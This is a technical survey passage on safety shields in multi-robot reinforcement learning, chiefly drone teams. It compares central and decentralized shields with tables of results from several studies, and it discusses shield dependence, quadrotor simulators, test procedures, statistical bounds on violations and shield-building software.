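Orange's average penalty also changes as blue learns. If blue comes to move right 90% of the time, orange's average penalty for the same move rises from 5 points to 9. Orange's surroundings have in effect changed, so its older records are misleading. This problem affects any team that learns together, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues note that such learning generally has no guarantee of convergence even without a shield. A central shield adds to the problem because a teammate's choice can determine whether a robot's own action is carried out. Cascading learning avoids the problem by training one robot at a time.

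With decentralized shields, each robot's correction depends only on its own action and observations. In 2024, Melcer and colleagues suggested that this consistency might make learning easier and so make up for the joint actions that decentralized shields rule out. They didn't test this explanation directly.

A decentralized shield can still favour one robot. If the blue robot has right of way into cell 3, only the orange robot receives penalties there, so orange learns to wait and blue learns to go. This is useful if blue has the more urgent delivery, but the algorithm that splits a central shield assigns right of way arbitrarily. Engineers should decide which robot has right of way before training, because a policy that has learned to wait may keep waiting after its robot gets priority.

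### What shielded teams earned

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues trained pairs of robots on four grid maps. Each robot earned 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other robot. They compared independent Q-learning, in which each robot ignores the other, with CQ-learning, in which a robot takes the other into account only where conflicts occur. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs of 1,000 episodes each. The study does not report how much the rewards varied.

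| Map | Independent Q-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, central shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | −10.2 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | −19.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 77.3 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | −160.2 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

On the MIT map, the central shield more than doubled CQ-learning's reward. But independent Q-learning without a shield earned an even higher reward, and its robots never collided in the evaluation. The result is therefore stronger evidence of CQ-learning's difficulties on this map than of the general value of shields.

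The factored shields' low score on the MIT map is also hard to interpret. Robots under these shields needed 30.0 steps on average, compared with 28.4 under the central shield, and that difference of 1.6 steps can't account for a 36-point gap in score. Hitting walls may explain part of the gap, and a few bad runs out of ten could also have lowered the average.

In 2022, Melcer and colleagues trained agents with independent Q-learning on the same maps for 2.5 million steps per run. The figures after ± are standard errors of the mean over ten runs.

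| Map and starting positions | Central shield | Decentralized shields | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, fixed | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 0.5 |
| Pentagon, fixed | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 89.7 ± 0.3 |
| Pentagon, random | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 |
| SUNY, random | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 |

The large differences on the MIT map disappeared in this study, though both the algorithm and the length of training had changed. Decentralized shields mostly matched central ones. Their drop from 89.0 to 82.0 on Pentagon with fixed starts could be due to chance, given the standard error of 5.8. The gaps with random starts on Pentagon and SUNY are more convincing, because each is more than twice its standard error.

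The 2024 study repeated these tests with 50 runs. With fixed starts on Pentagon, the gap nearly disappeared: decentralized shields scored 31.1 ± 0.5 and a central one 31.9 ± 0.6. Unshielded robots scored highest there, at 35.4 ± 0.7, and broke no rules in testing. With random starts, a gap remained, at 32.4 ± 1.9 for decentralized shields and 39.6 ± 2.8 for a central one. These figures are lower than those in the table because the study discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so reaching a target after ten steps is worth about 35 points instead of 100.

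Factored shields also reduced the reward in the "antipodal" task, one of the four-robot navigation tasks of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues. Unshielded robots collided thousands of times in this task, but each collision subtracted only 1 point, so robots could increase their reward by taking risks. In the "cross" task, rewards were similar with and without shields. Both results are averages over ten runs.

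The benefit was much clearer for two robots with momentum that could observe their relative position but not their velocity. In the 2022 study, over 50 runs with random starts, unshielded teams scored 33.2 ± 2.4, teams with a central shield 70.8 ± 1.7 and teams with decentralized shields 80.5 ± 1.4. The shields calculated velocity from successive positions, which the policies couldn't do because they had no memory.

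Decentralized shields did better than central ones in that test, which fits the idea that consistent corrections help learning. But this advantage didn't reappear in the 2024 study, where three kinds of decentralized shield scored between 26.0 and 28.8 and the central shield scored 29.7, with standard errors of 2.0 to 3.8.

Decentralized shields can reduce rewards substantially when robots rarely see each other. In the flashlight test described earlier, the robots had to keep moving and could see far only when a light was on. The table gives discounted rewards on the 6-by-6 grid with random starts, averaged over ten runs. Each column corresponds to a different recharge time for the lights, measured in steps.

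| Type of shield | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 ± 0.2 | 82.7 ± 0.7 | 83.5 ± 0.3 | 83.5 ± 0.3 |
| Central | 84.7 ± 0.3 | 83.7 ± 0.2 | 81.6 ± 0.9 | 76.9 ± 7.0 |
| Decentralized, remembering two past observations | 74.4 ± 0.4 | 72.0 ± 0.5 | 67.1 ± 0.7 | 62.9 ± 1.7 |
| Decentralized, remembering one | 74.9 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 56.0 ± 3.7 | 30.0 ± 12.7 |
| Decentralized, no memory | 65.4 ± 1.1 | 53.1 ± 1.2 | −20.6 ± 14.0 | −23.8 ± 15.8 |

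A shield's memory helped more when the robots had to go longer without light. Unshielded robots received about as much reward as those with a central shield, but broke the safety rule five to seven times per 100 test episodes.

Results on the 10-by-10 grid were less consistent. With a recharge time of 2, decentralized shields with a memory of one observation scored 57.2 ± 2.4, while the central shield scored 16.9 ± 14.3. With a recharge time of 4, the decentralized shields scored −55.1 ± 0.3 and the central shield scored 38.9 ± 8.0.

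### Does a shield speed up learning?

A shield can speed up learning because it keeps the policy out of unsafe states and takes over part of the task. In Könighofer and colleagues' two-drone delivery test, the hard part was avoiding the other drone. The shield handled this, and the shielded policy converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded one took. Pranger and Könighofer report that masked policies in grid worlds earned high rewards early in training.

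A shield can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues explain that replacing actions can limit exploration, and that visiting unsafe states sometimes helps a policy generalise. The effect also depends on how much risk the shield allows. In their second test, a drone delivered a package in gusty wind under shields that limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. The drone learned faster and collected more reward with the 3% and 5% limits than with the 0% limit or no shield. The 0% limit made it take a long detour around the buildings, which lowered its final reward.

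Melcer and colleagues (2022) found that no method learned significantly faster than the others on the four grid maps in their study. Shields may help less on these maps because the robots can easily learn to avoid each other.

Training with a safety filter can take fewer steps but more computing time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated Crazyflie using PPO and a filter that plans ahead at every step, and started each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe command. With both changes, the policy reached a return of 200 (out of a possible 250) in 2.5 times fewer steps than with ordinary training. But with the full method, which also penalised corrections, each step took about five times as long, so reaching that return would take roughly twice as much computing time. In a slower simulator that included the drone's internal software, the filter added only about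 14% to the time per step. Saving steps matters even more on a real drone, where each step takes flight time.

In theory, a shield need not lower final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained under a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with explicit safety constraints, even if the policy receives no information about the filter. The proof covers long-run performance, not how fast the policy learns. A shield built on a coarse grid may block the best safe route, and the policy then can't use that route however long it trains.

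### What happens when the shield is removed?

A policy can come to depend on its shield. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their simulated Crazyflie on a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting states, with and without the shield. The figures after ± show the spread of the results.

| Training method | Return with filter | Return without filter |
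|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for violations | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

The policy that performed best with the filter was almost useless without it. Larger penalties made the policies less dependent on the filter, but the largest also lowered the return with the filter on. All the policies broke the constraints without the filter, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. Policies trained without a filter had higher returns when they flew without one, partly because they could follow the path outside the permitted area.

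Adding a filter only after training can make the drone's motion jerky, because the policy may keep steering toward the boundary while the filter corrects it. In simulation, training with the filter and a penalty (weight 1) cut the rate at which the commands changed by more than half. On a real Crazyflie with the filter on, this policy scored 316.1 ± 1.4 out of 375 over five flights. A policy trained with no filter or penalty scored 263.5 ± 7.7, but one trained with only a penalty for violations reached 311.7 ± 4.4. A penalty alone could therefore account for most of the gain in return, though using the filter greatly reduced violations during training.

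Teams can also become dependent on a shield. Melcer and colleagues (2022) also tested shielded policies after removing the shields. On Pentagon with fixed starts, policies trained under a central shield averaged 66.9 collisions per 100 episodes, compared with 5.4 for those trained under decentralized shields and 4.8 for those trained without a shield. In the momentum test with hidden velocity and random starts, the three groups averaged 191.6, 235.1 and 115.7 safety violations, respectively. Some of these violations came from the 5% of test actions that were random. On the MIT map with fixed starts, no team collided even without its shield, so dependence varies with the task.

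Some training methods phase the shield out. This can preserve the policy's performance, but the safety guarantee ends when the shield is removed. If the shield stays on in flight, the policy's dependence on it isn't a problem in itself, though a policy that needs fewer corrections usually flies more smoothly.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. In its robot "touchdown" game, the filter searches for a safe action close to the policy's choice and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. A neural network judges which actions are safe, so the policy may also learn to rely on that network's mistakes.

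## Testing shielded policies in simulation

Simulation can show what a shield's model leaves out and whether the robots still complete their tasks with the shield on. How much a test can show depends on the simulator.

### Grid maps and particle worlds

Most papers on multi-robot shields use grid maps, where robots move from cell to cell, or particle worlds, where each robot is a point with a velocity. In the momentum test of Melcer and colleagues (2022), two robots start at rest, 9 units apart along each axis, and must pass each other. They break the rule if they collide, swap cells or get more than 10 units apart along either axis. The test does not include wind or delay.

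Such tests can reveal that a shield doesn't look far enough ahead or blocks too many actions, but they can't show whether an abstraction suits a quadrotor, because the simulated robots are hardly more complicated than the abstraction.

Some maps are also too easy to test a shield well. With fixed starts on the MIT and SUNY maps, unshielded robots had no collisions in 100 test episodes, so the shielded robots' collision-free record there is weak evidence that the shield works.

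MiniGridSafe, released in 2026 by Pranger and Könighofer, adds slippery tiles, accidentally repeated actions and scripted opponents to a popular set of grid worlds. It generates the shield's model from the grid automatically. This is convenient, but it means we learn little from tests in MiniGridSafe about the mistakes engineers make when they write models by hand.

### Quadrotor simulators

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a test suite for a single vehicle under safety limits. Its quadrotor moves either only vertically or in a vertical plane. Users set limits on the drone's state and commands, and the software reports at each step whether the drone has broken them. It can also disturb the commands, observations and motion, and vary the drone's mass and inertia. *Fuz-RL* (2026) still uses the suite.

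gym-pybullet-drones simulates several Crazyflies in three dimensions. It includes drag, ground effect and downwash (the air that one drone pushes down onto another), but no wind. Tayal (2026), in *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym*, keeps its aerodynamic formulas and adds gusts, turbulence, delays and sensor noise. One example has 12 drones crossing a circle. The user has to add a penalty or filter to prevent collisions. A faster version runs thousands of flights at once on a graphics processor, but it leaves out the aerodynamics and offers only three basic flight tasks.

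*Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes another successor, which also models how the rotors speed up and slow down. It can simulate thousands of drones together and reaches about 900 million steps per second. On a circle with a 3.5-second lap, its simulated Crazyflie was typically 60 mm from the real one, compared with 122 mm in gym-pybullet-drones. In October 2026, *UWB Meets Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026) added noisy position estimates based on radio beacons and motion sensors. This lowers the simulation speed by only about 20% on a graphics processor, so it is a practical way to test shields with imperfect position data.

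Repeatability matters more than speed when an engineer has to find the cause of a violation that occurs once in thousands of flights. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) runs the widely used Gazebo simulator in lockstep with the policy. The trajectories were effectively identical over 100 repeated flights, whereas the usual connection through messaging software introduced varying delays.

They also compared simulators on a workstation. GzDRL was fastest with 2 to 10 drones. With 20, the simulator from *Aerial Gym Simulator* (Kulkarni, Rehberg and Alexis, 2025) was fastest, at about 5,500 steps per second compared with 3,200 for GzDRL. At that speed, simulating 20,000 flights of 1,000 steps takes about an hour, not counting the time to run the policy and shield. *DiffAero* (2025) also puts several quadrotors in each environment, but according to Schuck and colleagues it supports swarms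 only with a point-mass model.

| Environment | Dynamics | Vehicles | Disturbances | Built-in safety rules | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maps | Moves between cells | Usually 2 to 4 | Usually none | Collisions | MiniGridSafe, 2026 |
| Particle worlds | Points with velocity | Up to 12 in shield tests | Usually none | Collisions | Varies by paper |
| safe-control-gym | Quadrotor in one or two dimensions | 1 | Forces, noise, mass and inertia | Limits on state and commands | In use in 2026 |
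| gym-pybullet-drones | Quadrotor in three dimensions | Several | Drag, ground effect, downwash | None | Two successors in 2026 |
| MuJoCo-Drones-Gym | Same, with optional motor lag | Several | Also wind, delay and noise | None | Released June 2026 |
| Crazyflow | Same, with detailed rotor dynamics | Thousands | Noise; users can add others | None, but detects collisions | Extended October 2026 |
| GzDRL | Same, with motor lag | Tested with up to 20 | Forces, mass and inertia | None, but senses contact | Released September 2026 |

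Benchmarks for safe learning often allow some violations. *CRAX* (2026) includes speed, height and boundary limits, which resemble airspace rules, but evaluates policies against an adjustable safety budget. The budget has to be zero to test a shield that should never allow a violation.

### The missing test

The main papers on multi-robot shields don't test a synthesized shield together with several learned policies and full quadrotor dynamics, let alone with wind or delayed observations added. The warehouse study of Bharadwaj and colleagues used a synthesized shield with three simulated drones, but an operator or planning software chose the drones' tasks. Choi and colleagues flew three real Crazyflies with learned policies, but used a barrier filter. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) includes a test with multiple Crazyflies, but it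 also uses a continuous controller instead of an automaton.

An engineer could build such a test from existing parts. MuJoCo-Drones-Gym has a standard interface for multi-robot learning and accepts waypoints and velocities as actions, which are the commands that automaton shields usually check. The engineer would still have to write the abstraction, add a margin for tracking error and connect the shield to the simulator.

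### A test procedure

A shielded team needs to be compared with at least three alternatives: a team with no shield and no penalty, a team with only a penalty, and a simple hand-written rule. Papers sometimes treat the first two as one. For example, the unshielded robots of Melcer and colleagues lost 30 points for each collision, so their "no shield" results belong to the penalty-only case.

A suitable hand-written rule is to brake whenever the proposed action would leave too little room to stop. In the barrier example, where two drones fly towards each other at 6 m/s each, they may hold their speed for another half second only if they are at least 16 metres apart (6 for travel during the half second, 9 for braking and 1 for separation). This rule takes minutes to write. A synthesized shield should do better where the rule is weak, such as when a drone is between two others or a zone is about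 to close. If it doesn't, it may not be worth hours of computation.

Every method should get the same training budget and start from the same states. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) is a good example, with six training seeds per method and, in its transport task, 500 shared starting states for each obstacle condition.

The shield also needs to be tested with bad policies. A well-trained policy may rarely propose a dangerous action, so a flight without violations might have been just as safe without the shield. Random actions, or a policy trained to cause collisions, test the shield much harder, and its guarantee should hold for these too.

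The next step is to vary the conditions one at a time, then together:

- **Team size and density.** Adding drones to a fixed area changes both. To double a team of four on a 40-metre square without changing the density, the square has to grow to about 57 metres.
- **Wind and delay.** If the shield assumes a delay of at most two steps, the test should cover zero, one and two steps, then three and four.
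- **Model error.** For training a Crazyflie policy, Tayal recommends varying mass by 20%, thrust by 15% and command delay by up to 50 milliseconds. The same ranges are a reasonable start for testing.

If a shielded policy breaks a guaranteed rule under the conditions the shield was designed for, there is a bug in the model or the software. Violations are unsurprising outside those conditions, so tests there are useful for measuring how quickly violations become common as conditions move further from the design.

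| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Violations | Share of flights with at least one, checked at every physics step |
| Interventions | Share of decisions the shield changes, and where it changes them |
| Deadlocks | Flights in which the robots stop making progress for a set time, such as 30 seconds |
| Task success | Share of flights in which every robot reaches its goal without a violation |
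| Synthesis | Time and memory, including failed attempts |
| Computing time per step | The average and the longest time on the drone's own computer |

Tests should count violations per flight as well as per robot. The paper on constraint manifold control reports the share of robots that stay safe. If two robots out of ten collide on every flight, that share is 80%, even though every flight has a collision.

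Tests should also measure the share of flights on which a team both finishes its task and stays safe, which *SafeDiSTL* calls the safe success rate. A team that does each on 90% of flights may do both on only 80%.

A policy's computing time can change how a quadrotor flies. In *Air Learning*, Krishnan, Boroujerdian and colleagues (2019) found that the same policy flew paths up to 40% longer on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, than on a desktop. Training with delays sampled at random from those measured on the Raspberry Pi cut the difference in flight time from about 38% to 0.5%. A shield test should also include the longest delay, which random samples may miss.

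### What zero violations prove

Suppose each flight has the same unknown probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The probability of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The bound is 3% after 100 flights without a violation, 0.6% after 500, and about 1.5 in 10,000 after 20,000. At that last rate, a company making 1,000 deliveries a day would still have a violation about once a week. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million flights without a violation. A single violation in 20,000 flights raises the bound from 1.5 to about 2.4 in 10,000.

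In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated quadrotor had to stay below a ceiling and between two walls. Every sampled episode was safe for every training seed. This result alone supports only an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe episode, and that bound depends on the number of episodes sampled.

The bound applies to one fixed policy, in one simulator, with starting states and weather drawn the same way each time. It doesn't strictly apply to the 20,000 collision-free episodes of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, because the policies were still learning. The bound also fails if engineers fix each bug they find and rerun the same flights until none has a violation, so they need new random flights for the final count.

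A proof covers every flight possible in its model, including those too rare to turn up in 20,000 simulated flights. But if the model leaves out downwash, the proof doesn't rule out a teammate's downwash pushing a drone below its minimum altitude. A simulator that includes downwash could reveal this problem in a few flights.

### Finding errors in the model

Waiting for crashes is a slow way to find modelling errors. Melcer and colleagues caught the serious bugs in their early abstractions, but all four maps shared one shield, so a single missed error could have affected the results on every map. They also warn that splitting an inaccurate central shield can't be expected to give good separate shields.

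Testing single steps is faster. The software puts the simulator in some state, carries out an action, and checks whether the abstraction lists the resulting cell as a possible successor. Any mismatch is an error, even if nothing crashes.

In the shared corridor, the two robots can occupy 30 pairs of different cells and have nine joint actions, so 270 simulation steps cover every combination of positions and actions. The step in which both robots try to move right from cells 5 and 6 would reveal the missing wall described earlier.

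A quadrotor has too many states to test them all. Random samples help, but the engineer should also test states at the edges of cells, at top speed, at steep tilt and in the strongest permitted wind, because errors are most likely there. The same check can run during full flights and record every transition the model didn't allow.

A model can also be too cautious. This error never causes a crash, so engineers can look for it by replaying safe flights by unshielded drones and examining every action the shield would have blocked. They can also test the software on small examples with known answers, such as the first corridor, where it should find 17 winning states and forbid 7 actions. Deliberately adding an error, such as deleting a gust from the model, shows whether the tests catch it.

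The simulator may be wrong too. Schuck and colleagues found that two other simulators left out the torque that a rotor exerts on the drone as the rotor speeds up. In both, the drone became unstable on a fast path that the real Crazyflie completed. Flight recordings are therefore the better reference where they exist. Kochdumper and colleagues note that engineers can derive a shield's disturbance bounds from measurements of the real vehicle. These bounds cover only the conditions in which the engineers took measurements.

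### Software for building shields

The choice of software depends mainly on the type of model:

| Tool | Use |
|---|---|
| Slugs | Solves worst-case games from temporal logic rules; Melcer and colleagues used it for their central shields |
| Uppaal Coshy | Builds grid shields for continuous motion by sampling |
| Tempest and TempestPy | Build shields from models with probabilities or opponents |
| Storm, PRISM and PRISM-games | Calculate probabilities in such models, but don't produce ready-made shields |
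| COOL-MC and MoGym | Check trained policies, but don't correct them in flight |

TempestPy, the 2026 library from Pranger and Könighofer, is the easiest to connect to ordinary learning software. The engineer writes a model in the PRISM language, a query such as "the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps", and a threshold such as 5%. The library then adds a pre-shield or post-shield to any environment that uses Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. The engineer also has to write the translation function mentioned earlier, unless they use MiniGridSafe.

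In Tempest's games, only one player acts in each state, so a team's simultaneous moves have to become turns: the blue robot chooses an action, then the orange robot does, and then both move. Orange's safe actions may then depend on what blue chose. This works for a central shield, but separate shields built this way would require the robots to communicate at every step.

Tempest also stores every state individually, which limits it to small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add a more compact representation, along with automatic model translation for the robot simulator Isaac Lab and the multi-robot interface PettingZoo.
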